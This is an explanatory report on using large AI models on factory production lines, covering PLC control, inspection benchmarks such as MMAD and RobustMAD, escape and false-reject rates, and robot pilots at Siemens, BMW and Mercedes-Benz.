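# Large AI models on factory production lines: reliability, explanation and data protection

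## Production lines and the AI models proposed for them

A production line is a series of stations where machines, robots and people shape, assemble and check a product. Dedicated industrial computers have controlled such lines since about 1970. Some lines now also use small AI models, each with a single task, such as telling scratched parts from clean ones. Manufacturers and researchers would like to use foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The language models behind ChatGPT are the best-known kind. A foundation model might inspect a new product without being trained specifically for it, help to write a machine's control program, or describe to an operator in words what is wrong with a part. It would have to work where some answers are due within a fraction of a second, stoppages are expensive and much of the data is secret.

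### One part on its way down the line

A fuel injector needle is a thin steel pin that opens and closes the flow of fuel into an engine. When a needle arrives at a grinding station, a sensor detects it and signals a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads the sensors and switches the machines on and off. The PLC continuously repeats a cycle of reading its inputs, running its program and setting its outputs, which typically takes tens of milliseconds. If the program's conditions hold (part present, guard door closed, coolant flowing), the PLC starts the grinding wheel. When another sensor measures the right diameter, the PLC stops the wheel and sends the needle on.

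*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a control loop in which a sensor measures something, a controller works out a command from the measurement and a target value, and an actuator such as a motor or a valve carries out the command. Engineers write every condition in an ordinary programmable logic controller (PLC) program, and nothing in it is learned from data. They can read the program to find out why a machine stopped.

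The inspection camera comes further along the line. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Ethirajulu Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) describes a station that Bosch in India runs in series production for needles of this kind. A motor turns the needle in steps of 20 degrees, and at each of the 18 positions two cameras, synchronised with the PLC, take one picture each. One small model outlines flaws around the seat, the end that seals. Another checks the shaft to determine whether the needle is bent or badly aligned. Ten fixed rules, which the engineers took from existing quality standards, then determine whether the flaws on the seat matter, based on their position, type, size and number. The result is either OK or not OK.

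Inspection can pass a defective part, which is called an escape, or throw out a good one, which is called a false reject. Bosch's test covered 380 needles, 104 of them defective. When any detection in any picture was enough for rejection, the station caught all 104 but also threw out 159 of the 276 good needles. Switching on the ten ordinary written rules, without changing the models, reduced the false rejects to 30, and the station still caught all 104 defective needles. Repeated views also matter, because the seat model found only 37% of the flaws that people had marked in single test pictures, but a flaw it misses from one angle may show up from the next.

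The part has moved by the time the model classifies it, so the system has to track it to act on the right one. *DeltaVisionX* (Sobh, Nahhas and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the usual method on a tabletop line that sorts chocolate bars. A webcam films the belt from above, and a small model on a laptop takes about 100 milliseconds to recognise which of four kinds of bar is in view. An encoder under the belt gives a pulse each time the belt advances by a fixed amount. When the model detects a bar, the PLC stores the current pulse count in a queue. Once the count has grown by the known distance from camera to piston, the PLC fires the piston and the bar slides into its bin. Because the PLC measures distance rather than time, the piston still hits the right bar when the belt speeds up or slows down. The line handles 80 bars a minute, though bars that touch or overlap can still cause errors.

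Slower models can cause a timing problem because the PLC stores the count when the model's answer arrives, and the bar has moved a little since the camera photographed it. Engineers can allow for a steady delay, but a delay that changes from picture to picture would make the piston miss. The mechanical part of the job is quick by comparison. In *A.R.I.S* (2026), which describes a sorter for electronic waste, an air-driven paddle takes about 20 milliseconds to swing out and the same to return.

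### From the sensor to the company network

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Engineers commonly draw OT and IT together as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, and programmable logic controllers (PLCs) are at level 1. Level 2 holds the screens operators use to watch and adjust a line. Level 3 serves the whole plant and includes the manufacturing execution system, which tracks orders and parts, and the historian, a database of past measurements. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's network, with its email, accounts and internet access.

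NIST recommends keeping the OT network separate from the company network, partly because the machines on each are managed differently. An office computer can restart at noon to install an update, but restarting a PLC may stop production, so plants plan outages days or weeks ahead and test changes thoroughly beforehand. OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and some of it lacks encryption or even password protection. Email and web browsing on the same network would give attackers a way to reach it. Plants also put people's safety first and then the process, whereas IT departments put the confidentiality and integrity of data first. Where data have to cross between the networks, firms can place a buffer network between them and allow only approved traffic through.

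AI models are currently used on both sides of this boundary, with smaller models mostly below it and larger ones above. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, places predictive machine-learning models at levels 0 to 3. Some modern PLCs can run very light ones. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5 and may use data exported from the plant. For a large model to act on the line, the plant therefore has to install a powerful computer on the plant floor or send its data up to the higher levels.

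### Small models and foundation models

The model in the chocolate-bar line is a good example of a small, single-purpose model. Sobh and colleagues took about 100 photographs of their products, drew a box around each bar by hand, added rotated and noisy copies of the pictures, and trained the model for several hours on a rented graphics processor. It recognises four kinds of bar. Adding a fifth would require new photographs and another round of training. According to *Beyond CLIP* (2026), a study of defect detection from a few examples, training a custom model for each inspection task is still the standard approach.

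*Large Scale Foundation Models for Intelligent Manufacturing Applications* (Zhang, Dereck and colleagues, 2023) had already listed the problems with small models before large models had done much in factories: small models generalise poorly, their decisions are hard to interpret, each handles one task, and good labelled data cost a lot. Foundation models promised to help especially with generalisation and with handling more than one task. *Towards Industrial Foundation Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues) defines them as models that learn from massive, diverse data without human labels and often have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It is less clear that they help with interpretation, since the same paper points out that size makes a model's inner workings harder to understand.

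A factory can use such a model with or without further training. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on data from the task. Zero-shot use involves no such training and at most a written instruction. *Beyond CLIP* tests a method between the two, in which the user describes the inspection criteria in text and supplies as few as two reference images for each possible verdict. The model's parameters do not change.

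Small and large models are less distinct than the terms suggest. Bosch made both of its needle models by fine-tuning networks that others had trained on large collections of general photographs, so fine-tuning is already an old practice in factories. Foundation models are new in their breadth, above all in their ability to follow instructions in ordinary language and do jobs they were not trained for.

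### Four kinds of model and their jobs

Four kinds of foundation model figure in plans for factories. The table gives each its most typical job, though in practice the jobs overlap.

| Kind of model | Job | What goes in | What comes out | When the answer is due | What an error can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Assisting engineers and operators | A question, with manuals, signal lists and existing programs | An explanation or control code | While a person waits | Waste an engineer's time; as code on a running PLC, damage machinery |
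| Vision-language model | Inspecting parts | Pictures and a description of what is acceptable | A verdict, the flaw's place and type, a description | Before the part reaches the reject gate | Let a defective part through or throw out a good one |
| Time-series model | Watching machines | Readings such as vibration, current and temperature | A forecast, or a flag for unusual behaviour | Within moments for a breaking tool, within days for slow wear | Miss a breakdown or stop a healthy machine |
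| Robot model | Handling parts | Camera images and an instruction | Movements | Continuously, while the arm moves | Drop the part, hit something or injure someone |

Of the models proposed for production lines, language models are the furthest from the moving parts until someone loads the code they write. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant for PLC programmers that was built at the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA and demonstrated on a small machine that sorts metal discs by colour. The engineer first supplies the plant's list of inputs and outputs, its signal names, its hardware modules and its existing programs. For each question, software retrieves the relevant pieces and passes them to the model. The researchers also had to explain where the disc magazines stood and in which order the belt passed the pistons,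 because signal lists don't describe the physical layout.

Kersting and Benndorf's assistant has four levels of access: it gives advice, writes code, has the code compiled (translated into a form the PLC can run), and loads it onto the PLC. The engineer has to request or confirm each step beyond advice. This matters because a program can compile without errors and still push the wrong disc off the belt. They accept that only tests on the hardware or an expert's review would catch that, and they have not yet measured how often it happens. CISA is stricter about safety decisions in OT, saying that plants "almost certainly" should not use language models for them.

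A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, which makes it the natural candidate for the inspection camera. *GenAU* (2026) sets out what a practical inspection system should deliver: whether there is an anomaly, where it is, what type it is, and visual evidence that a person can interpret. Few existing models do all of this. Some locate defects well but provide little description, while others describe defects fluently but don't mark the pixels. *GenAU* combines these abilities in one model but reports that adding descriptions made it somewhat less accurate at detecting and outlining defects. Much of the research has gone into anomaly detection, which means finding parts that differ from normal ones. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) points out that this is not enough when inspectors must name each defect and trace its exact outline. Bosch's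 rules, for instance, work only if the model supplies a flaw's type and size.

Time-series models are trained on many series of measurements and can forecast how a new one will continue. If the real readings differ greatly from the forecast, something about the machine may have changed. According to *FactoryNet* (2026), a project to collect industrial data for such models, most of them are trained on web, financial or ecological data. *FactoryNet* offers the reasonable hypothesis that these models may confuse a heavier load on a robot arm with a change in how the arm moves. *VLT* (2026) reviews another approach, which converts the readings into text or images for a language model to process instead of using a specialised model.

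How quickly a model must produce a result depends on the fault. CISA gives a hypothetical example in which a plant wants 30 days' warning of a generator failure. A model for that job could take all night. CISA identifies the risk that staff will replace good equipment too early, and says false alarms must be rare because operators tire of them.

*Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes language models mainly as planners that turn an instruction into steps or program code for other software to execute. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that vision-language-action models link camera images and the instruction directly to the robot's actions. Unlike the programming assistant's output, these movements happen without an engineer reviewing each one first.

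Judging by publications, interest in these models is large. The literature search for *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (2026) returned 2,341 distinct records, though this count does not measure use in plants.

### Requirements, and how they collide at the inspection camera

Wang and colleagues list eight properties that industry needs from a foundation model, among them reliability, explainability, low latency and privacy. For a model on a production line, the demands come to these:

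- The model must make few enough errors, and the plant must be able to establish this before it depends on the model.
- An explanation should be faithful, meaning that it reports what the decision depended on; a plausible explanation merely convinces people, and a correct one makes true statements about the part.
- Where nobody can explain a model, the plant needs other grounds for relying on it.
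- Someone has to supply training data, including examples of faults that a well-run line seldom produces.
- Pictures, measurements and programs can reveal how a firm makes its product, and they must not leak through the model.
- Connecting the model must not open a path for attackers to the controllers.
- The model should keep working when the machine, the product or the plant changes.
- Its latency, the time from input to answer, must fit the job.
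- It must cost less than what it replaces.

Bosch could replace the two small models at its needle station with one vision-language model that also explains each rejection, but writing the explanations would take time. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture for Automated Defect Reasoning and Report Generation* (Malikussaid and Gohar, 2026) describes a language model of 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned to write reports on damaged wind-turbine blades, that produced 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second on one modest graphics processor. At that rate, a 50-token report would take about a second, while on the chocolate-bar line the next bar arrives after three quarters of a second. The station could instead let a small model decide and have a large one describe the rejected needle afterwards. The gate would then act in time, but because the large model took no part in the decision, its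 description could be true of the needle and still give the wrong reason for the rejection.

A stronger model may be too large to run in the plant. Wang and colleagues note that computers near the machines generally cannot run complete foundation models, so the model would have to run in the cloud, in a provider's data centre. Pictures of the needles would then leave the site, the verdict would depend on an outside connection, and the boundary around the plant's OT would have one more opening. Bosch treats even the station's cycle time as confidential, so it would probably be reluctant to send out the pictures.

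A larger model may not be worth its drawbacks. Given the same evidence of damage, Malikussaid and Gohar's small model wrote better reports than a general model with 671 billion parameters, because it had been fine-tuned on examples from its own field. A plant that wants the same result has to collect such examples itself, and they can be scarce. Bosch had only 27 pictures of one of the eight flaw types on its needles.

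## How far factories have got with large models

Most of the industrial foundation models that researchers and companies have described are prototypes or short trials. Announcements are hard to compare because people use the same words for different stages. In April 2026, for example, Siemens announced that a robot on wheels had moved crates at its electronics plant in Erlangen, Germany. The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens' Erlangen plant* (2026) reported a successful deployment, while Siemens's press release described a successful test.

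### Prototypes, pilots and routine use

A prototype is a working version built to test an idea, usually in a laboratory. One example is the small disc sorter on which Kersting and Benndorf demonstrated their programming assistant. A pilot runs in a real plant with real parts, but only for a limited time or at a few stations, with people ready to take over. In routine production use, the plant relies on the system shift after shift and loses output when it fails. Bosch's needle inspection has reached routine use, though with small models.

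Technology readiness levels are a finer scale, which NASA devised for space hardware. At level 1 researchers know only the basic principles, and at level 3 they have a proof of concept. At level 4 the technology works in a laboratory, at level 6 it has worked in a demonstration under realistic conditions, and at level 7 a prototype works in its intended setting. Level 9 means normal operation. A pilot on a running line is therefore at about level 7. Companies sometimes call such a pilot a "proof of concept", which makes it sound less advanced than it is.

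### What the published research covers

*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, a review from May 2026, applied this scale to agents, defined as systems where a foundation model interprets the situation and chooses actions instead of only writing text. The search returned 2,341 publications. A language model scored each one's relevance from its title and abstract, and the reviewers then read the most promising papers in full. They kept 88, all of which describe a concrete application or case study.

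Of these 88 systems, 14 were at levels 1 to 3, 66 (75%) at levels 4 to 6, and eight (9.1%) at levels 7 to 9. The reviewers conclude that teams can build a laboratory demonstrator quickly but rarely get it into operation. The share at levels 1 to 3 would be larger if the review had included purely conceptual papers. The eight systems at levels 7 to 9 are not necessarily in routine use, because a prototype is enough for level 7. The levels are approximate, because many papers don't state one and the reviewers had to infer it from the description of the tests.

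Only 19 of the 88 papers deal with controlling production and manufacturing. The largest group, with 34 papers, covers power grids, cloud computing, transport and similar operations, and another 28 are about engineering and design. The review therefore found at most eight foundation models in advanced use on production lines, and probably fewer.

The systems also do different work from older industrial agents, which mostly followed rules or solved optimisation problems. In an earlier survey of those older agents, planning made up 36% of the purposes recorded, and helping users did not appear. Among the 88 newer systems, 71 help a user, 23 control something and 15 plan. The reviewers suggest that unreliable output may be one reason so few plan. When a system assists a user, its mistakes matter less if the user notices them.

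The reviewers also collected the limitations that the papers' authors reported, 308 mentions in all. The eight most frequent themes were these:

| Limitation | What it includes | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Tests only in simulation, in a laboratory or at one site | 44 |
| Hallucination and instability | Invented facts, wrong numbers, answers that differ from run to run | 33 |
| Data | Too few data, or biased and synthetic ones | 33 |
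| Computing cost and latency | Slow answers, expensive computing, trouble with many requests at once | 29 |
| Sensitivity to wording | Results that change with the phrasing or order of an instruction | 22 |
| Integration | Poor fit with existing software, data formats and automation equipment | 20 |
| Use of tools | Wrong calls to other software, code or plans that do not run | 17 |
| Privacy and security | Data leaks, dependence on outside providers, manipulated inputs | 16 |

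The review warns that firms may not publish the systems that work. A manufacturer with a model in daily use may want to keep it from competitors, may have signed confidentiality agreements, and gains little from writing a paper once the prototype stage is over. The 9.1% is therefore a share of the scientific literature and can't be used to estimate how many factories use such systems. The review also warns that its search ended in September 2025, so it leaves out later work.

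The second warning is that the number of mentions does not measure how serious a problem is. Privacy and security come last in the table, yet a firm as guarded as Bosch might reject a system on those grounds alone. The research setting probably affects the counts as well. A prototype in a university laboratory involves few trade secrets and attracts few attackers, so its builders have little reason to write about either, but they notice at once when the model makes up a signal name.

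Some of the strengths reported in the papers should also be read with caution. The reviewers recorded 27 systems as able to respond in real time, but they relied on the authors' claims. Several papers gave no response time, and in some cases the fast part was a sensor module rather than the foundation model.

### Robot models against 149 criteria

*Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assesses robot models in more detail. It checks the papers on 324 models that can handle objects against 149 criteria for industrial use. Kube and Hadwiger work at Siemens, and Kube also co-wrote the review of agents, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

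Kube and colleagues derived the criteria from 125 publications on industrial robots. They extracted eleven general demands, including safety, precision, real-time performance and cost. They also listed 47 aspects of a robot system, such as its hardware, its memory and its documentation, and asked what each demand would mean for each aspect. They condensed the resulting 517 combinations into the 149 criteria. Some criteria apply to the model itself and others to what surrounds it, such as whether users can find documentation of the training data.

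Checking 324 models against 149 criteria takes 48,276 decisions, too many for people to make in a reasonable time. Kube and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 instead. It received one paper and one criterion at a time, so that earlier decisions could not influence later ones. It had to quote its evidence and answer no unless the paper clearly supported a yes. The run took more than five days.

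To check the results, an expert scored three of the models without seeing GPT-5.1's answers. Those answers matched the expert's in 96.6% of the 447 decisions. Agreement was high partly because the expert found only 31 criteria fulfilled, so a program that always answered no would have matched 93% of the time. GPT-5.1 missed seven of the 31 (22.6%) and marked eight others as fulfilled that the expert had rejected.

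Kube and colleagues treat their scores as a cautious lower bound because GPT-5.1 missed some criteria that the expert credited. The sample gives little support for that, since GPT-5.1 also credited criteria that the expert did not, and its total was 32 against the expert's 31. For the model π0, the two agreed on only one of the six criteria that either had credited. Some disagreements were about the wording of a criterion. OpenVLA, an open robot model, needs 10 to 150 demonstrations to learn a new task. GPT-5.1 accepted this as learning from little data, but the expert did not. The averages over hundreds of models are more trustworthy than any single decision.

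The best model, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 18 of the 149 criteria, or 12%. The next four each met about 11%. Gemini did best on adaptability, meeting 44% of the criteria, the highest share any model reached on any of the eleven demands. It met none of the criteria for precision, real-time performance, or cost and integration.

Models across the field did worst on safety. Only 3.4% met even one safety criterion, compared with 4.9% for real-time performance, 5.2% for working with people and 7.1% for cost and integration. About three quarters met at least one criterion for adaptability, and about the same share met at least one for benchmarking. The pattern hardly changed from year to year. Researchers do write about the neglected subjects. GPT-5.1 found passages on reacting to hazards in real time in 81% of the papers, but judged that only one of 324 models met that criterion.

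A score of 12% does not mean that a model is 12% ready for a factory, because all criteria count equally, although a plant could do without some and not others. The scores also depend on what researchers reported, and researchers writing about a robot model have little reason to describe the fence or emergency stop that a plant would add. The low scores for safety and integration still show how much of the work would fall to the plant or its suppliers. Kube and colleagues collected their last papers in October 2025, and several companies have put robots on working lines since then.

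### Robots in working plants

The robot at Erlangen, the HMND 01 Alpha from the British startup Humanoid, has a humanlike upper body on wheels. According to Siemens, in a two-week trial the robot placed crates on a conveyor belt and set them down at a handoff point, where people took over. The Next Web writes that the companies reported more than eight hours of autonomous work, 60 moves an hour, and over 90% success in picking up and placing the crates.

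At that pace the robot makes 480 moves in eight hours. If exactly 90% succeeded, 48 would fail, or one every ten minutes on average. A robot that notices a failed grip and tries again loses a few seconds, whereas a dropped crate may need a person to clear it, and a success rate does not distinguish the two. The trial was a pilot by the definitions above, and a fairly demanding one because the robot was connected to the plant's production systems.

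Google DeepMind reported a higher success rate in November 2026, when it announced its Gemini Robotics 2.5 model. In a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts with 96% success, or one failure in every 25 attempts. The figure comes from the developer. It does not show that the robot was better than the one at Erlangen, because gripping car parts is different from gripping crates and the two companies may have counted failures differently. To judge the result, a plant would also need to know the number of attempts, the robot's speed, and how often someone had to help.

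Figure, an American robot maker, reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, loading sheet-metal parts into a fixture for welding. It said they handled more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours of running time, an average of about 72 an hour. Figure also said the robots contributed to more than 30,000 cars. This is the number of cars that received these parts, and does not measure how much of the work the robots did.

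Months of work on real cars are stronger evidence than a two-week trial, because wear, odd parts and software faults have time to appear. Figure aimed for more than 99% correct placements per shift and no human interventions, but the totals of parts and hours don't show how often its robots met either target. The robots also did only one repetitive task, with the same family of parts arriving at the same fixture. That work is useful, but it is a weak test of the breadth that is supposed to distinguish a foundation model from a small one.

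Another Siemens project at Erlangen involves a less regular job. Electronic components arrive at the company's plants on packaged reels, which someone has to unpack before the machines can use them. Daws (2026), in *Siemens robot foundation models unpack component reels*, writes that Siemens "is developing" robots to unpack deliveries, which suggests that they are not yet in routine use. Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production* (2026) presents the wider programme as a push towards autonomous factories.

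Elektronikpraxis' *Physical AI automatisiert unberechenbare Wareneingänge bei Siemens* reports that Siemens receives about 5.3 million reels a year in some 600,000 packages, or roughly nine reels to a package. This volume shows why Siemens would want a robot to unpack them, but it doesn't measure how well the robots work. The useful measurements would be how many packages they empty without help, how long each takes and how many reels they damage.

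### Large models that help the staff

Other large models at Erlangen do not control moving machinery. In a press release of October 2026, Siemens describes a planning agent that it developed with the chip maker Nvidia and has been testing in live production. When new orders come in, the agent proposes several production plans and shows the planners how each would affect the plant. A digital twin, a computer simulation of the whole plant, checks each proposal before anyone carries it out. Siemens says that this can save up to 20% of costs, but the release gives no average, and a plant may save much less.

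Siemens also uses large models to prepare inspection. Engineers used to wait several weeks for the first physical prototypes of a new circuit board before they could train the cameras' vision system. Now Nvidia's world models, which generate realistic pictures of physical objects and scenes, help to produce training images from the board's design data. Siemens says this reduces engineering effort by up to 85%. Unlike inspection benchmarks, this figure doesn't count the finished system's errors. The large model runs before production starts, so its speed matters less than it would at the needle station.

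Siemens says its Erlangen plant uses more than 100 AI algorithms in production, logistics, inspection and maintenance, but does not say how many are foundation models. Many are probably small models, because the plant has been introducing digital technology for more than a decade.

Siemens sells the Eigen Engineering Agent for programming controllers, which carries out engineering tasks as well as making suggestions. Siemens says the agent is available to more than 600,000 users of TIA Portal, its software for automation engineers, but far fewer may have tried it or let it write programs for real machines. A product on general sale is still further along than the laboratory assistants that make up much of the research literature, which fits the review's warning about what firms publish.

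Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, wants an approach to smart manufacturing that it can copy from one site to the next. Tu (2026), in *Foxconn expands AI deployment with smart manufacturing across sites worldwide*, reports "initial results" in injection moulding, computer-controlled machining, mounting components on circuit boards, and production scheduling. This could mean anything from a promising test to a system in daily use. The AI in these processes may not be a foundation model, since a small model can monitor a cutting tool for wear. Foxconn also plans to use digital twins and physical AI, the industry's term for AI that controls robots and other machines.

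## How reliable a model must be on a production line

The single success rate given for the robot at Erlangen counted every failure alike. In inspection, a plant has to count the defective parts a model passes separately from the good parts it rejects, because the two errors can differ greatly in cost. How many of each the plant can accept depends on those costs and on how rare defects are, so no single percentage is enough to define a reliable model.

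### Escapes, false rejects and rare defects

Accuracy is the share of all parts that the model judges correctly. The escape rate is the share of defective parts that it passes, and the false-reject rate is the share of good parts that it rejects. When Bosch switched on the written rules at its needle station, accuracy in the test rose from 58% to 92%, while the escape rate stayed at zero.

More than a quarter of the needles in that test were defective, a rate no working line could sustain. Suppose instead that a line makes 10,000 parts, 0.2% of them defective, and that a model catches 95% of the defective parts and passes 95% of the good ones.

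| | Model rejects | Model passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective parts | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Good parts | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 518 | 9,482 | 10,000 |

The model misses one defective part and rejects 499 good ones, so under 4% of the rejected parts are defective. Its accuracy is 95%. A program that passed every part would be 99.8% accurate and let all 20 defective parts through, so accuracy is a poor guide when defects are rare. A supplier could correctly describe the one missed part as 5% of the defective parts or as 0.01% of the parts shipped, so a buyer has to ask which figure a brochure uses.

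The model in this example rejects about 26 good parts for each defective one it catches. If nobody re-examines the rejected parts, inspection saves money only when letting a defective part through costs more than 26 good parts. That is probably true of an injector needle that could damage an engine, but probably not of a chocolate bar with a crooked wrapper.

Low escape rates are hard to prove. Bosch's station missed none of 104 defective needles, but a station with a true escape rate of almost 3% would have a one in twenty chance of doing the same. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a station would have to catch about 300 defective parts without a miss. A line where 0.2% of parts are defective has to make about 150,000 parts to produce that many.

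Repeatability means that the same input gets the same answer. Language models don't guarantee this, because the software usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, though tiny rounding differences between runs can still change an answer. A repeatable model may still be wrong every time. If the model isn't repeatable, and staff put rejected parts through again and accept a second verdict of OK, every defective part they retest gets another chance to pass.

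A model is robust if its answer stays the same under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a slightly darker picture or a reworded question. A fully repeatable model, which always gives the same answer to the same input, can still lack robustness. This matters on a moving line because no two pictures are identical.

### The MMAD benchmark

Most comparisons of vision-language models for inspection use the same test, *MMAD* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024). It has 39,672 multiple-choice questions about 8,366 pictures from four public datasets, covering 38 kinds of product and 244 kinds of defect. More than a third of the pictures show packaged supermarket goods, which are quite different from machine parts.

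The questions fall into seven tasks. The first is to decide whether the object has a defect. Four others cover the defect's type, location, appearance and likely consequences, and the last two cover the object itself. In the standard setting, the model also receives one picture of a defect-free example. OpenAI's GPT-4V drafted the questions from pictures with the defects marked in red, and 26 people spent more than 200 hours checking the drafts.

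*AD-Copilot* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 82.3% for its 7-billion-parameter model of the same name. Several of the team also built MMAD, though they trained the model on other kinds of product. Anomaly-LR, from *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (Yeh, Chang and colleagues, 2026), has the highest average in the table below. It was fine-tuned on about a fifth of MMAD and tested on the rest. *Inspect Before You Decide* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes EVAD, a method in which an existing model, left unchanged, examines enlarged parts of each picture. The paper also supplies the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.5. Companies have since released stronger general models, which may do better.

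| Who or what answered | Average of seven tasks (%) | Good or defective? (%) | Where is the defect? (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three researchers in anomaly detection | 86.7 | 95.2 | 92.3 |
| Five lay people | 78.7 | 86.9 | 85.6 |
| Anomaly-LR | 87.1 | 75.4 | 81.6 |
| AD-Copilot | 82.3 | 74.0 | 76.4 |
| EVAD | 81.4 | 78.9 | 71.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.2 | 83.1 | 67.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
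| GPT-4o (2024) | 74.9 | 68.6 | 55.6 |
| Guessing | 28.6 | 50.0 | 25.0 |

Anomaly-LR is 20 percentage points behind human experts at judging whether a part is defective, and it is behind lay people too. Its average score across all tasks is still higher than the experts'. The models make up the difference on the other tasks, especially naming the object, where Anomaly-LR scores 98%, but a plant already knows what it is making.

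The human scores are rough estimates. Eight people answered a sample of 177 questions, about 25 per task, and the experts were researchers rather than factory inspectors. A gap of 20 points is still too large to be explained by the small sample.

### Why a multiple-choice score is not an escape rate

Even MMAD's score for telling good parts from defective ones doesn't give an escape rate, because it is the mean of the accuracy on good pictures and the accuracy on defective pictures. AD-Copilot's 74% could mean that it is right about 74% of the time on both, that it catches every defect but rejects about half the good parts, or that it accepts nearly every good part but misses about half the defects. At 74% on both, the line with 10,000 parts would have about 5 escapes and 2,600 false rejects.

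The average can also barely change while defect detection gets much worse. Without the defect-free picture, AD-Copilot's average fell only from 82.3% to 79.2%, but its F1 score for detecting defects fell from 74 to 36. F1 combines the share of defective parts that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right, so at least one of these must have fallen sharply.

Answer options help the model as well. A question about a defect's type reveals that there is one, and a question about its location offers a short list of places. Jiang and colleagues also had AD-Copilot draw a box around each defect without any options. The overlap between the box and the real defect area reached half of the total area the two covered in only 21% of cases, although the model picks the right place from a list 76% of the time. The boxes would matter more for written rules like Bosch's.

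### Conventional detectors on the same pictures

PatchCore, a widely used conventional detector, learns only from pictures of good parts. It runs them through a pretrained image network and stores a numerical description of each small patch. For a new part, it measures how far each patch's description is from the nearest stored one. A large distance means the patch looks unlike anything on a good part. *Quality Inspection of Printed Circuit Board Pin Insertion via Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes a circuit-board application in which 108 pictures of correctly inserted pins were enough to train it.

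The inspection model outputs a score, and the plant chooses the threshold above which the station rejects a part. Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also rejects more good parts. With a language model that answers yes or no, the plant can set a threshold only if it can read the probability the model assigns to its answer.

*Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) compares detectors on MVTec AD and VisA, two of the four image sets in MMAD. PatchCore was best on MVTec AD at giving defective parts higher scores than good ones. WinCLIP, an older vision-language method that needs no training on the product, did moderately well there but was far worse at marking where the defects were.

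These results can't go into the MMAD table because they measure how well scores separate good parts from bad ones at all thresholds, whereas MMAD counts right answers. PatchCore also learns from many pictures of good examples of each product, while a model tested on MMAD gets one. This advantage is fair for a plant that makes the same part for years, because it can take such pictures at almost no cost. Jiang and colleagues, who created MMAD, also regard finding anomalies as fairly easy for existing detectors.

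One hope was that language models would help detect logical anomalies, such as a missing or misplaced component, which conventional detectors trained on surface damage struggle to find. So far, general models struggle with them too. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B, a freely available model, correctly judged 87% of the MVTec AD pictures but only 63% of those from a set built around logical anomalies.

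### RobustMAD: blur, poor light and leading questions

MMAD uses clear pictures and fixed answers. *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without them, mainly on models of about 4 billion parameters, small enough for a plant to run on its own computers. It used 410 pictures of 20 kinds of object, including screws, cables and circuit boards, with 4,510 multiple-choice and 7,380 open questions. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and twelve reviewers spent about 560 hours checking them.

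Some questions are about the object, some ask for defects in a single picture, and some ask for a comparison with a defect-free example. Others contain a false premise, such as a question about the voltage rating printed on a medicine capsule, and a good answer points out the mistake. All the questions were then repeated with worse pictures, half with motion blur and the rest with reduced brightness and contrast.

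GPT-5 graded the open answers from 1 to 5 against reference answers that people had checked. Five other people graded a 5% sample, and GPT-5's grades agreed with theirs 93.8% of the time. GPT-5 may still grade answers that resemble its own too highly, since it also drafted the reference answers.

| Model | Object (%) | Defect, one picture (%) | Defect, with good example (%) | Unanswerable (%) | All multiple choice (%) | All, blurred or dark (%) | Open answers (1 to 5) |
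|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 80.8 | 55.0 | 56.7 | 50.3 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 2.10 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.0 | 91.9 | 76.2 | 73.7 | 58.6 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 2.89 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.1 | 74.2 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 82.3 | 79.6 | 2.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 97.6 | 76.6 | 84.9 | 86.0 | 88.3 | 86.1 | 3.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.5 | 86.1 | 86.8 | 97.1 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 3.71 |

Blur and poor light lowered the models' scores only slightly. Qwen3-VL-4B lost about two points overall and nearly four on defects in a single picture, while Gemini 3 Flash lost less than one point. These disturbances were generated by computer at a fixed strength, so a dirty lens or a failing lamp could do more damage. Some individual errors were bizarre. One model mistook a blurred bottle for a lens, and another mistook an oil-stained tile for a small sea creature.

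Qwen3-VL-4B found open questions much harder than multiple choice. It recognised almost every object when it could choose from a list, but only 73% of its open answers earned a grade of 3 or more. These answers were usually clear and to the point, but lost marks for wrong facts and missing details, such as the location of the defect or a second defect. With a single picture and a list of answers, the model was right about defects 80% of the time for general objects, but 61% for cables, transistors and circuit boards, which need technical knowledge.

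The unanswerable questions led to hallucinations, or invented facts. Phi-3.5-Vision gave a voltage for the medicine capsule and a diameter for a bottle cap that wasn't in the picture. A factory worker who asks about the wrong part number could also get a confident but invented answer.
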